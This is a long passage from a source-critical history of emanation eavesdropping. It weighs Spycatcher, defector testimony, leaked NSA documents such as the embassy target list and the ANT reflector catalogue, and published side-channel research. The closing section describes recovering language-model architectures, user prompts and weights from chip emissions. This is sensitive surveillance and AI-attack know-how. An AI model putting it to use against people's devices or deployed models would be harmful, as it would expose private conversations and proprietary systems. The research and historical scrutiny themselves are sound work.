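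The mole theory also gave Wright a reason to overrate his equipment. Robarge notes that after early successes against Soviet bloc targets, almost nothing worked well for long during the 1950s, and that Wright concluded a mole was betraying the operations. Faulty microphones or the targets' routine precautions could also have explained the failures, so to blame a traitor, Wright had to believe that his equipment was good and that ordinary Soviet security would not have defeated it. The coldspur review similarly argues that MI5 should have worked out why its operations failed before it looked for someone to accuse. The failures that Wright attributed to treachery may be the most useful part of his evidence for judging how reliable British emanation collection was.

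Wright knew more about microphones than about codebreaking. coldspur's *HASP*, an essay on his account of wartime Soviet radio traffic, treats his testimony as dubious. He had not broken that traffic, or the Egyptian or French traffic. He could know at first hand that a microphone picked up a cipher machine, but he depended on GCHQ to tell him how many messages the agency had read as a result.

### What supports each claim

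The table separates Wright's claims about methods from his claims about results.

| Claim | Evidence that does not come from Wright | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| He explained the Great Seal microphone when the Americans could not | FBI papers show that the Americans understood it in 1952 | He may have solved it independently, but he was wrong about the Americans |
| ENGULF recorded a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London | A CIA officer's earlier memoir describes the same method elsewhere | Plausible |
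| ENGULF let Britain read Egyptian messages throughout Suez | None found in the accounts discussed here | Second-hand even for Wright |
| STOCKADE recovered French text from cables | The CIA recovered plain text from a signal line in 1951 | Method sound, but duration and value rest on Wright |
| RAFTER could detect a receiver and its frequency | Any radio engineer can reproduce the effect | Method certain, but results against spies rest on Wright |

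The CIA memoir is Philip Agee's *Inside the Company*, published in the mid-1970s. Agee, who had served in Latin America, described a CIA operation in Montevideo that used microphones to pick up the workings of a Hagelin machine in the Egyptian embassy. He can't have copied Wright, whose book came out more than ten years later, though Wright or Greengrass could have read Agee. Cram calls Agee a disgruntled former employee, so the best support for Wright's account comes from another aggrieved memoirist. Even so, Agee had no obvious reason to invent a technical detail that didn't help anyone's political case.

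Other details make the method believable without confirming the operation. Ryon Page had already raised the problem with American rotor machines. *Whitehall wiring* (Aldrich, 2012) describes a British panic in the early 1950s over signals that cipher machines gave off, which could travel up to two hundred yards and which copper pipes and central heating could make worse. Partly in response, the government set up a separate agency for communications security in 1953. By 1956 several people in London would have known that cipher machines leaked, and Wright need not have been the one to think of exploiting the leaks.

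If historians found files proving that GCHQ read Egyptian telegrams during Suez, this would not confirm ENGULF, because codebreakers might have broken the Hagelin without using its sound. A confirming document would have to mention the microphone or the wheel settings. Similarly, the failure of Britain's application to join the Community does not show whether STOCKADE worked. President de Gaulle vetoed the application in January 1963, and Britain could not have prevented the veto just by reading French messages.

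Almost every later account of these operations derives from *Spycatcher*. Seven of the works named so far describe at least one of the operations.

| Account | Operations | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DeYoung | French embassy | The manuscript |
| *The looking-glass world of spying* | ENGULF | The book, under review |
| *Book Review* | ENGULF | The book, under review |
| Anderson | All three | Tate's book, which relies heavily on Wright |
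| Crypto Museum | All three | The book, reference articles and an obituary |
| Citizendium | RAFTER | Credits Wright with the disclosure |
| University of Warwick | RAFTER | Tells it as Wright's operation |

*The looking-glass world of spying*, a review printed in a New Zealand newspaper in February 1988, shows how claims grow in the retelling. It credits Wright with developing a way of tapping cipher machines that let the British read secret Egyptian messages "for the length of the affair". Anderson, who had Tate's research to draw on, says only that Wright helped to develop such techniques. The review also repeats the story that the Americans could not understand the Great Seal device. Annan had repeated it in 1987, and Robarge did so in 2025, about ten years after the FBI released its papers. Robarge repeated the story even though his own review criticised Tate for too often using Wright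 as his only direct source on MI5's activities.

Academic history has the same weakness here. Easter cites *Spycatcher* in nine of thirteen consecutive notes on British and American collection, and in eight of those nine it is the only source. Agee is the source for much of the rest. Christopher Andrew, the official historian of MI5, had access to its files, but Robarge complains that he cites them only as "Security Service Archives", so outsiders cannot check which document supports which statement. Anderson notes that Andrew rejected the case against Hollis.

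A similar story about the CIA has spread in much the same way. In 1955 and 1956 the CIA and SIS tapped Soviet cables from a tunnel under Berlin, monitoring 28 telegraph circuits and 121 voice circuits. In *Wilderness of Mirrors* (1980), the journalist David Martin reported that the CIA could pick out faint traces of plain text on some of the enciphered lines and had not told the British. Cram, who thought highly of the book, wrote that Martin had spent more than two years interviewing retired CIA officers. The claim fits what the CIA found on its own mixer in 1951, but it remains unverified. George Blake, the KGB's agent inside SIS, had told the KGB about the tunnel before digging began.

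### What defectors could know

Soviet defectors gave Western services information that no Western memoirist could, but they also had reasons to exaggerate. A defector depended on his hosts for protection and money, and they lost interest when he had nothing left to tell them.

The most influential defector was Anatole Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961. He told Western services that the KGB had penetrated them deeply and was deceiving them on a vast scale. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counter-intelligence, believed him, and Wright's search for moles drew on the same claims. Golitsyn's reputation also benefited from stories he may not have told. Annan's review credits him with identifying Kim Philby, the KGB's agent in SIS, a story Angleton's admirers had been spreading for years. According to Cram, when the director of the CIA asked his counter-intelligence staff about this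 story, they said it was false.

By contrast, services believed the information from Michal Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer, because they could check it, whatever they thought of his judgement. He came to believe that he was the last of the Romanovs, the Russian imperial family, though Cram thought him sensible on everything except his ancestry. MI5 had caught several Soviet agents with his information. Goleniewski argued to an interviewer that Hollis was therefore innocent, because a Soviet mole at the top of MI5 would have helped those agents to escape.

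Information about hidden devices can be checked in the same way. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, told the CIA that the KGB had hidden microphones in the American embassy in Moscow, and Americans found them that year. Angleton's staff suspected that the KGB had sent Nosenko to discredit Golitsyn and to hide Soviet links with Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin. The CIA's Soviet division disagreed, and the dispute went on for years.

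The microphones did not settle whether Nosenko was a genuine defector, because the KGB might have given them up to make a false one look genuine, especially if it believed that the Americans were about to find them anyway. His sincerity doesn't matter for the history of eavesdropping, because the microphones were in the walls either way. His information is weaker on emanations, because the finds confirmed that the KGB had placed microphones, not that it had used them to read cipher machines. Someone on the operational side of the KGB might know where the microphones were without knowing what its codebreakers did with the recordings.

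Viktor Sheymov would have been better placed to know. He worked on the security of the KGB's own communications until the CIA smuggled him out of the Soviet Union in 1980, and he later published a memoir, *Tower of Secrets*. His job required him to know how foreign services might read Soviet machines, including from their emanations. He would not necessarily have known which foreign machines the KGB was reading, because other departments did that work and intelligence services keep such departments apart.

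Project Gunman gives a rough test of what Sheymov knew. The Soviets had been altering the embassy's typewriters for more than three years when he left, yet the search began with a warning from an ally, not a defector. Sheymov may not have known about the typewriters, or his warning may have been too vague to prompt an inspection. The CIA may also have failed to pass on something useful, which would be consistent with the distrust between the agencies at the time. The first explanation is the simplest. If it is correct, even a KGB communications specialist could be unaware of one of the KGB's most successful attacks on a machine, so a defector's failure to mention an operation is poor evidence that it did not exist.

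The most direct Soviet evidence on emanations comes from writers who never defected. Easter concluded that the Soviets had read the British embassy's messages in Moscow by exploiting the sound and radio emissions of its Rockex cipher machines. For Soviet attacks on Western embassies, he draws partly on American diplomatic telegrams and a Russian article on the history of cryptology by Emelyanov, Larin and Butyrsky. Russian authors have a patriotic reason to exaggerate Soviet successes, but they don't need asylum and had no stake in the Western arguments about moles. American officials wrote the telegrams at the time, before anyone had a story to sell. Aldrich independently lists Rockex among the machines the British thought potentially vulnerable. Together these sources support the claim better than any one would alone, but none is a Soviet file containing a British telegram.

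### The KGB's own plans

In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, who had become chairman of the KGB after the failed coup that August, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, plans of the KGB's listening devices in the new embassy building in Moscow. Governments almost never disclose their own operations in this way. Bakatin could order his staff to produce the engineering documents, whereas a defector brings only what he can remember or carry.

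Bakatin also controlled what the plans contained. The Americans already knew about the bugging, so the KGB lost relatively little by handing over the plans, and doing so let him show good faith at a time when Moscow wanted Western help. His officers might have resented the order and left things out without telling him. If they did so to protect the KGB's methods, they would most likely have omitted devices it still used elsewhere.

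The Americans could test the plans against the devices they had found themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors had found 100 devices before the handover and that 80 of them were on the plans. The plans would then seem to cover about 80 per cent of the devices in the building. If the plans listed 400 devices, the true total would be about 400 / 0.8 = 500, with around 100 missing from the plans. Inspectors would already have found 20 of those, leaving about 80 on neither side's list.

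This estimate works only if a device inspectors had found was no more likely to be on the plans than one they had missed. The KGB had watched the Americans search the building for years, so it could have listed every device they had found and left out some of the others. All 100 would then appear on the plans, and the calculation would wrongly suggest that the list was complete. The Americans could prove the plans were incomplete by finding a single unlisted device, but they could not prove the plans were complete.

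Even accurate plans would have covered only what builders had put into one structure, not implants in equipment that the Americans brought in later or receivers in the buildings across the street.

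## Leaked documents since 2013

Bakatin decided which plans the Americans received, but no government had agreed to release the intelligence documents that journalists began publishing in 2013. Many came from Edward Snowden, a systems administrator who had worked at NSA as a contractor and gave reporters a large collection of its internal files. At least one other person seems to have leaked more. Officials wrote these documents for colleagues at the time, so they are closer to the operations than a memoir written decades later. A few of them concern emanations, and one names the buildings that NSA was targeting.

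### Fifty entries for embassies and missions

NSA's *Close Access SIGADs*, dated 10 September 2010, lists operations against foreign diplomats in Washington and New York. A SIGAD, or signals intelligence activity designator, is a code that NSA uses to identify the source of an intercept. Each of the 50 codes in the list stands for one method at one site, and a glossary explains the methods.

| Method | NSA's explanation | Entries | Dropped, or soon to be |
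|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLANDS | Collection from implants | 19 | 11 |
| VAGRANT | Collection of computer screens | 12 | 10 |
| LIFESAVER | Copying of hard drives | 12 | 7 |
| MAGNETIC | Sensor collection of magnetic emanations | 2 | 2 |
| MINERALIZE | Collection from an implant on a local network | 2 | 1 |
| PBX | Telephone exchange | 2 | 0 |
| DROPMIRE | Laser printer collection; also passive collection of emanations with an antenna | 1 | 0 |

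The MAGNETIC entries were for the Indian and Japanese missions to the United Nations. Boak had estimated that even strong magnetic fields reach about 30 feet, so NSA's sensors were probably inside the buildings or just on the other side of a wall. The DROPMIRE entry was for the European Union's embassy in Washington. VAGRANT belongs in the same group because another leaked NSA document shows that the agency's staff read the screens by radio. Including VAGRANT, 15 of the 50 entries involve emanations or illumination.

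NSA also listed implants at 13 of those 15 sites. The exceptions were South Korea's UN mission and Taiwan's New York office, where VAGRANT was the only method. NSA therefore mostly used these methods where it had already placed a device inside, and in some cases that device may have made the screens readable.

NSA had dropped, or was about to drop, 12 of the 15 methods. It made the decision by country, so the cuts don't necessarily mean that the methods worked badly. It marked every entry for 13 governments, from Bulgaria to Vietnam, and none for Brazil, the EU, France or Greece. The list includes a note to check the status of the "authorities", so the reason was probably legal or political.

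All 50 entries are in the United States, and the list's heading for overseas collection has nothing under it. In the United States, NSA didn't have to hide from the local police and could work with the FBI, whose implants have their own term in the glossary. An entry is good evidence that NSA had set up an operation at that address, which is more than Boak's lectures provide for any foreign target. The entry does not show how much NSA read there, or whether the same method would have worked in Moscow or Beijing.

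### How the list came out

The press first reported the operations on 30 June 2013. *New NSA spying allegations rile European allies* (Jordans, 2013) reported that Der Spiegel had seen parts of documents from Snowden about eavesdropping on EU offices in Washington, New York and Brussels. *New NSA Leaks Show how US is Bugging its European Allies* (MacAskill and Borger, 2013), in the Guardian, reported that one document listed 38 embassies and missions as "targets".

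Le Monde published the list itself that October, but with only the four French entries. Its readers could see NSA's definition of MAGNETIC but not that India and Japan were the targets. A version that included the other countries became public on 13 May 2014, according to *Close Access SIGADs* (2014), the American Civil Liberties Union's page for the document.

Even the fuller version may be incomplete. It has 26 cover names for sites, well short of 38. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper that reprinted the Guardian's report, listed Turkey as a target, but the 2014 version has no Turkish entry. Someone may have removed entries before publication, or the Guardian may have combined the list with another document. Either way, a country's absence from the published list is poor evidence that NSA did not target it.

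The list is very likely authentic. The NSA document came from Snowden, and the American government never disputed that he had access to the agency's files. Several newspapers also worked from the same collection.

### Conflicting descriptions of DROPMIRE

The Guardian quoted a 2007 document in which DROPMIRE was "implanted on the Cryptofax at the EU embassy, DC". The Cryptofax was apparently a commercial encrypted fax machine, which the embassy used to send cables to foreign ministries in Europe. The reporters took DROPMIRE to be a bug.

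The NSA's 2010 glossary defines DROPMIRE both as passive collection of emanations with an antenna and as collection from laser printers by "purely proximal access", with a note that it is "NOT" implanted. Perhaps colleagues, like the Guardian, had mistaken it for an implant. A July 2008 data sheet for a portable NSA radar names DROPMIRE as one of the radar's main uses, which conflicts with the first definition because aiming a radar at the target isn't passive.

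These descriptions are consistent if DROPMIRE was a general name for reading what a machine prints. A laser printer draws a page line by line, switching its laser on and off, so the signals inside it follow the image. An encrypted fax machine must decipher a page before printing it, so a collector who picked up the printing signals would get the plain text, as with the 131-B2 mixer. Staff could have used an antenna at one site, a radar at another and some kind of implant in 2007. This is a guess, and the 2007 document may use "implanted" loosely.

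### The catalogue of December 2013

*Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2013), published in Der Spiegel on 29 December 2013, described an internal document of about 50 pages that looked like a mail-order catalogue. A division called ANT made the products, mainly for NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. Prices ranged from nothing to $250,000. Most of the products were software implants, altered plugs or equipment for tracking mobile phones. Seven pages of NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2013) describe radars, reflectors, or equipment for processing the signals they returned.

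| Product | Purpose | Date of page | Unit price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTX4000 | Portable radar for VAGRANT and DROPMIRE | July 2008 | Not given | Operational, near the end of its life |
| PHOTOANGLO | Replacement radar, a joint project with GCHQ | About 2008 | $40,000 (planned) | In development |
| NIGHTWATCH | Computer that rebuilds the picture on a screen | July 2008 | Not given | At the end of its life |
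| RAGEMASTER | Reflector in a monitor cable | July 2008 | $30 | Operational |
| SURLYSPAWN | Reflector on a keyboard line | April 2009 | $30 | Signal processing unfinished |
| LOUDAUTO | Reflector for speech in a room | April 2009 | $30 | Signal processing unfinished |
| TAWDRYYARD | Beacon for finding other reflectors | April 2009 | $30 | Signal processing unfinished |

RAGEMASTER was small enough to hide in the ferrite, the lump near the end of many monitor cables. A VGA cable carries the brightness of red, green and blue on separate lines, and RAGEMASTER tapped the red one. When an operator aimed a steady radio beam at the cable, the reflection strengthened and weakened with the red signal. The receiver mixed the reflection with the original beam, which cancelled the beam's frequency and left the video signal.

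NSA's engineers had found by experiment that the red line gave the clearest picture. Black text on a white page would show up well, since white contains full red and black contains none, but red text on white would vanish because both contain full red.

The operator then had to work out how often the monitor started a new line and a new frame, so that the processor could put each part of the signal in the right place. NIGHTWATCH could also average up to 65,536 frames, which cut random noise by a factor of 256, the square root of the number of frames. At 60 frames a second, this took about 18 minutes, and the picture had to stay still the whole time. If a page stayed on the screen for only one minute, the operator could average 3,600 frames and cut the noise by a factor of 60.

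These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an operator could extend the range. Returned power falls with the fourth power of distance, so the signal's amplitude falls with the square. In open space, cutting the noise amplitude by a factor of 256 would therefore extend the range by a factor of √256 = 16. Raising the CTX4000's power from two watts to its maximum of one kilowatt, with external amplifiers, would multiply the range by 500^(1/4), or about 4.7. Walls and interference would reduce these gains. NSA gave no range for RAGEMASTER, and the only range given for finding a reflector is 50 feet, within which TAWDRYYARD was "quite easily" detectable.

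SURLYSPAWN used a simpler signal. A keyboard sends its data as a series of high and low voltages. The device produced pulses at a rate that varied with the voltage, so the radar operator could read the sequence from the pulse rate. It needed no software on the computer, and the installer had to touch the target only once.

LOUDAUTO captured speech instead of data. Crypto Museum sees it as a development of EASYCHAIR, the CIA's response to the microphone in the Great Seal, combined with techniques from later bugs. The reflectors were thus a modern form of a method that was already more than fifty years old.

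According to the NIGHTWATCH page, the signal could come from a general-purpose receiver as well as from a radar, so some VAGRANT collection may not have needed a radar beam.

### From an offer to an operation

A catalogue page shows that NSA offered a product or planned to. Some pages also record whether the product had been used. One program for attacking firewalls had been "deployed on many target platforms", while another for phone SIM cards had been released but not deployed. In April 2009, the software or equipment needed to process signals from SURLYSPAWN, LOUDAUTO and TAWDRYYARD was not yet available. The catalogue therefore gives no evidence that NSA had used SURLYSPAWN to read keystrokes by then.

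The evidence that RAGEMASTER was used is stronger. Its page lists it as operational and made as needed. The TAWDRYYARD page describes the beacon as typically used to find "deployed" RAGEMASTER units, so some were in place by 2009 unless the page describes an intention. Seventeen months later, the list of embassies had 12 entries for VAGRANT, the kind of collection RAGEMASTER was designed to support. Together the two documents make it very likely that NSA read computer screens in foreign missions by illuminating reflectors. Neither identifies a site where RAGEMASTER was used, and the 12 entries might include cases where NSA relied on the monitor's own emissions.

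The reflector's $30 price understates the cost of using it. NSA also had to get the altered cable into the building, put a radar within range and pay staff to operate it. Its planned price for the radar alone was more than a thousand times the reflector's. After the catalogue appeared, IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, pointed out that radio devices on offline computers were far less widespread than NSA's mass collection of internet and phone records.

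### Who leaked the catalogue

Der Spiegel did not name its source, but the evidence points to somebody other than Snowden. James Bamford, a journalist who has written about the NSA for decades, searched Snowden's files electronically and found no reference to the catalogue. Schneier (2014), in *The US Intelligence Community has a Third Leaker*, attributed the leak to a second leaker and guessed that this was an NSA employee or contractor in Germany. Many people assumed the source was Snowden, as Brian (2014) did in the title *Hackers use Snowden leaks to reverse-engineer NSA surveillance devices*.

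Electrospaces' *Are the Shadow Brokers identical with the Second Source?* (2017), a post on a blog about signals intelligence, adds an argument based on how Der Spiegel credited its stories. Newspapers usually credited Snowden and normally named in the byline whoever supplied the files on his behalf. Neither Der Spiegel's article on the catalogue nor its main article on the hacking unit credited him with the documents, apart from one slide. The activist and journalist Jacob Appelbaum appeared in both bylines, so he may have been the go-between. In August 2022, Electrospaces still listed the catalogue among documents not attributed to Snowden, and the leaker's identity remains unknown.

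The same blog suggested that the leaker might be connected to the Shadow Brokers, a group that began publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. Both sets of leaks included documents from NSA's centre in San Antonio, which is unusual. But the blogger later accepted that the thief and the publisher could be different people, and added a 2020 report that might link the Shadow Brokers to Russian intelligence.

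The catalogue is harder to judge because its leaker is unknown. Snowden took the embassy list, so a historian can ask what he had access to and why he took it. The catalogue's leaker might have copied everything on one office computer, or chosen the pages that would most embarrass NSA. Electrospaces noted that the documents it attributes to this person expose methods more than abuses, which would suit someone who wanted to damage the agency.

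NSA declined to comment on the catalogue. Cisco denied working with any government to alter its products, and other manufacturers told Der Spiegel that they knew of no such modifications. These statements could be true even if the catalogue is genuine. The Shadow Brokers' releases are better evidence that it is. The tools had names that appeared in the catalogue, and in 2017 the group released a manual for UNITEDRAKE, which the catalogue lists as a way of installing some of its implants. Working software is much harder to forge than a page of text. The releases directly support the catalogue's pages on hacking, but they support its pages on reflectors only by association, since nobody has published an NSA reflector.

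The embassy list offers some support for the reflector pages because it uses the terms VAGRANT and DROPMIRE in compatible ways. A forger could have taken the terms from Le Monde, which had published the glossary two months earlier. But forgery is unlikely, because faking the whole catalogue would have taken detailed knowledge of NSA's software.

### Rebuilding the reflectors

Michael Ossmann, a wireless security researcher who designs radio equipment, tested whether such devices could work. He presented the results in August 2014 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Motherboard's *Let's Play NSA! The Hackers Open-Sourcing Top Secret Spy Tools* reported that he began by inviting people to leave if they did not want to hear about leaked classified information.

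Ossmann wrote in his talk summary, *The NSA Playset*, that nobody had publicly demonstrated this kind of radar eavesdropping before. He had built and tested his own reflectors, and he offered to give some away. Brian's report describes two devices, one that sent images from a monitor cable and one that collected keystrokes from a keyboard cable. According to a press account quoted in Schneier's *Building Retro Reflectors*, the simplest needed little more than a tiny transistor and a two-centimetre wire as an antenna. Ossmann received the signals with software-defined radio, in which a computer does most of the processing that older receivers did with circuits.

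One person with modest equipment could therefore build what NSA had described, and a price of $30 is believable. The experiments also show that the processing, which SURLYSPAWN lacked in 2009, was not a fundamental obstacle. In a later talk, *RF Retroflectors, Emission Security and SDR* (2015), Ossmann reported on further attempts to reproduce the techniques with open-source hardware.

Ossmann's results are weaker as evidence about NSA. He started from the catalogue's description, so his test would also have succeeded if a competent forger had invented a workable device. A demonstration in a room does not show how far the method works through the walls of an embassy full of other electronics, or whether guards would notice the beam. Before the leak, outsiders could only guess which secret methods were worth testing. His work came about eight months after the catalogue was published.

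### The CIA's history of Crypto AG

The fullest leaked account of how a state read foreign ciphers describes rigged machines, but it affects how much codebreaking success historians should attribute to emanations. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported on a CIA history, completed in 2004, of the Swiss company Crypto AG. Boris Hagelin, whose machines the British and Americans had bugged in Egyptian embassies, had founded the firm. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it. The company sold weakened cipher machines to more than a hundred countries, and the NSA could read much of their traffic without going near an embassy. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

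The Post read the whole CIA history, but its source allowed it to publish only excerpts. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. The CIA's historians had an interest in the story because they were recording a success their own agency shared with NSA and the Germans, and they called it the intelligence coup of the century. The reporters could compare the history with a separate German account from 2008. The two services had reasons to remember the operation differently, since the partners had quarrelled over money and over spying on allies. Readers who have only the excerpts can't check much of this themselves.

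If a file showed that NSA was reading a Crypto AG customer's telegrams in 1980, the customer's weakened cipher machine would be a more likely explanation than a microphone beside it. The CIA's ownership of Crypto AG also reduced the need to collect emanations from those customers. Such collection could still have been useful against governments that bought their machines elsewhere, or against offices where the interesting documents never went through a cipher machine.

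### What leaks leave out

Journalists withheld some of what leakers gave them. Parsons, who did research with the Snowden documents, wrote in *NSA Summaries* that some very interesting ones were never published because publication would have harmed national security. Documents on emanation methods would be natural candidates for withholding, because they expose a technique and seldom involve the privacy of ordinary citizens, the main public-interest argument for publishing. The embassy list made news partly because its targets were allies.

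The leakers' access also limited the material. Snowden's position gave him unusually wide access, but he could take only what was on the systems he could reach. A leak of only Boak's lectures would likewise have left out whatever NSA kept for more highly classified publications.

Leaks shortened the disclosure lag for a while. The public learned of the embassy list less than three years after its date and of the catalogue about five years after it was written, compared with 64 years for the Bell discovery. But the newest technical documents in the large American leaks are now old. Electrospaces dated the latest Shadow Brokers files to October 2013 and the latest of the CIA hacking files that WikiLeaks began publishing in 2017 to March 2016. Later leakers mostly disclosed finished intelligence. The files that Jack Teixeira, an American airman, posted online by 2023 mainly concerned the war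 in Ukraine, and those that the CIA analyst Asif Rahman leaked in 2024 concerned Israeli plans to strike Iran. Such reports describe events for officials and usually contain little about the equipment that collected the information.

Russian and Chinese leaks have been fewer and narrower. In 2023 a group of news organisations published the Vulkan files, from a Moscow contractor that worked for Russian military and security services. In February 2024 someone posted internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on a public code-sharing website. News coverage of both leaks dealt with hacking, surveillance and influence over the internet, and neither is known to describe emanation collection. The closest item is an i-Soon device, disguised as a portable battery, for attacking Wi-Fi networks from nearby. Those networks transmit on purpose, so the device is not an example of emanation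 collection.

Leaks from two software contractors are unlikely to reveal emanation work, which needs antennas, receivers and people near the target. A Russian or Chinese service would probably do much of it in its own laboratories. Even on the generous assumption that one contractor in ten worked on emanations, leaks from two chosen at random would miss the subject 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The same applies to American leaks. If Snowden had worked for a company that only wrote software, the public would know nothing of the MAGNETIC entries for India and Japan.

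## Published experiments and how far they trailed secret work

Academics who test whether a machine leaks data buy the machine, put an antenna or a probe near it, and publish what they recover. They call this side-channel analysis, and it covers radio signals, sound, power use and timing. Other laboratories can repeat the experiment, so the evidence doesn't depend on what officials redact or what retired officers remember.

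If a small university team can read a screen through a wall, an intelligence service can do so under the same conditions, because its engineers can read the paper and buy the same equipment. A successful experiment therefore shows the minimum that states can do under the conditions tested. A service may be able to do more with better receivers, more computers or unpublished methods. But reading a screen from 45 centimetres does not show that anyone could read it from the street, or that a spy could get an antenna that close.

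The time outsiders took to publish things NSA already knew is one basis for guessing how far secret capabilities exceed the public record.

### Three gaps between secret and open work

| Technique | When NSA knew | First open publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a screen from its radio signal | By July 1981 | 1985 | At least 4 years |
| Telling keys apart by their sound | By 1973, perhaps by 1966 | About 2004 | At least 31 years |
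| Reading a machine's activity from its power supply | 1950s | 1999 | At least 40 years |

In a 1981 volume of lectures, Boak wrote that testers could now show a sceptical official a legible copy of his own screen, and could recover the picture in real time from hundreds of yards away. Four years later Wim van Eck, a Dutch engineer, published a similar demonstration. *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (2025) describes van Eck's paper as the first unclassified research on emanations and reports that he used very cheap equipment, so cost can't explain why no outsider had published earlier.

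The keyboard case depends on the KL-15 recording that Boak played to his students. In 2004, the IBM researchers Asonov and Agrawal published a paper on telling a keyboard's keys apart by sound.

The two power findings differ more than the table suggests. In the 1950s NSA's engineers noticed that a cipher machine's supply voltage shifted with the number of rotors in motion. In 1999 Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published differential power analysis, which recovers a cipher key by comparing many measurements of the power a chip draws. The second method is much more general, and the released papers do not show when NSA first had anything like it. If NSA first had such a method in the 1980s, the real gap is less than 20 years.

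The screen gap has the opposite problem. It is short partly because the count starts with screens. If the count starts with the spikes that Bell's researcher saw in 1943, van Eck's paper came 42 years later. The choice of starting point depends on whether reading a screen counts as a new discovery or a new use of an old one.

The dates are also uncertain. NSA may have known something before the date of the declassified paper that describes it, so the true gap between secret and published work may be longer. The gap would be shorter if someone published an obscure paper before the well-known one.

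The table can include only techniques that NSA has admitted and academics have published, so it also leaves out cases that might change the comparison. NSA knew by 1973 of leaks that it has never explained, and if academics have still not published one of them, the gap for that leak is already more than 50 years. The table omits techniques that academics discovered before any agency, because no agency has announced that a university found one first.

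The three minimum gaps average 25 years. That lag can't literally apply to every attack academics published in 2026, because NSA could not have attacked hardware in 2001 that did not yet exist.

### Why the gap may have narrowed

Academics can now buy many of the chips that a state would want to attack, whereas in the 1950s outsiders could not buy an American cipher machine to experiment on. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) reported measurements on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in October 2022. A secret laboratory could have measured that card at most about three and a half years earlier, though it could have known the general method for much longer.

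The equipment is also cheaper, and researchers can reconstruct screens with software-defined radio and two free, open-source programs, TempestSDR and gr-tempest. Machine learning has replaced some of the specialist analysis. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) turned radio recordings into pictures and gave them to an existing neural network trained on ordinary photographs. In a pilot test with 30 words, it identified the right word 98.3 per cent of the time. A network trained only on the recordings reached at most 22.2 per cent on pictures of the same kind and size.

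Outsiders have also had hints about where to look, as when Ossmann rebuilt NSA's reflectors from a leaked catalogue.

However, intelligence services can use the same tools and read the open literature, while academics can't read classified research. The services also have experience that universities don't get, such as choosing a room near an embassy or running a receiver there for months. The gap has probably narrowed more in physics and signal processing than in operations.

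### Screens and phones

Van Eck worked on cathode-ray tubes. Modern digital cables such as HDMI are harder to read because their encoding makes the signal a poor guide to the brightness of each point. In *Deep-TEMPEST* (2024), researchers trained a neural network to reconstruct the picture from the signal, and released their software. Its average character error rate was more than 60 percentage points lower than that of earlier open tools, so those tools must have misread most of the text.

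Two studies from 2026 tested the display of a mock-up Brazilian voting machine. In *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter–Ballot Linking*, researchers put an ordinary television antenna about 45 centimetres from the screen, on the other side of a masonry wall, and saw the vote "91" in real time. They knew the screen's resolution from public documents, which made it easier to line up the picture. *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information* describes a similar test in which the voting screen was still recognisable even though the radio took only 1,200 measurements for each line of 1,650 points, including the blank margins. A ballot display is an easy target, though, because it shows a few large digits in a known layout, which can be read with far less detail than a page of small print.

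These ranges are much shorter than the hundreds of yards in Boak's account, which is about four decades older. The academics used cheap antennas and different displays, and probably had no reason to try a greater distance. A short range in an open paper may therefore reflect what was convenient in the laboratory rather than a decline in ability.

In *Capacitive Touchscreens at Risk* (2026), researchers also recovered phone unlock codes from touchscreen signals, with nearly 61 per cent accuracy at 25 centimetres, the greatest distance they tested. Accuracy was higher when the probe was closer.

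### AI chips: structure, conversations and weights

Experiments on AI hardware have tried to recover a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), its inputs and outputs (what users type and what the model answers), or its weights. An attacker who has the architecture but not the weights knows the model's design but can't run a copy of it.

A neural network's architecture is the easiest part to recover, because different layers take different amounts of time and power, and an eavesdropper can see these differences in the signal without decoding any numbers. Researchers have recovered architectures from small processors and from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Horvath and colleagues cite earlier work that did so from a distance. In their own recordings of a language model, they could plainly see how many words or word fragments it generated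 and how much longer it took when it handled more requests at once. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) studies how to protect Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip. The researchers scanned the chip with a probe to find where its signal was strongest, then located the layers in the recording with methods from earlier work on recovering network designs.

Alhalawani and colleagues tried to recover conversations with a language model. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small public model, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and held a probe against the underside of the board. After training on well over a thousand recordings of each of 50 mostly medical words, their system picked the right word from the 50 in 97.2 per cent of cases. When it had to choose from the model's whole vocabulary of 128,256 words and fragments, it still identified those 50 words correctly 94.3 per cent of the time.

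It did much worse on words it had not trained on. The correct word was among its 100 best guesses 67 per cent of the time, but almost never among the first five. That could reveal that a conversation was about illness, but not which illness.

The researchers also reconstructed users' requests and recovered the key word in 88.7 per cent of them. But every request asked the model to say "hello" and one other word, so the test was much easier than recovering a real conversation. They also fixed the processor's speed, used a marker signal to line up the recordings, and took the test and training recordings from the same collection. A different board on a different day would probably give worse results.

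### Recovering weights

To recover weights, researchers use a method that others developed against cipher chips. They know the input, guess a weight, and predict the signal it would produce. Suppose the input is 3 and a chip's signal grows with the number of ones in a result's binary form. A weight of 5 gives 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four ones, while a weight of 4 gives 12, or 1100, which has two. One recording is too noisy to tell these apart, but over thousands or millions of recordings with different inputs, the predictions from the correct guess should match the signal best.

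Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this method on Nvidia's Jetson computers, which companies build into products such as cameras and drones. They knew of no earlier recovery of weights from a GPU through physical signals. They opened the computers, placed a probe at the best spot, and assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and had an identical device to practise on.

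The table compares their results with the later experiments.

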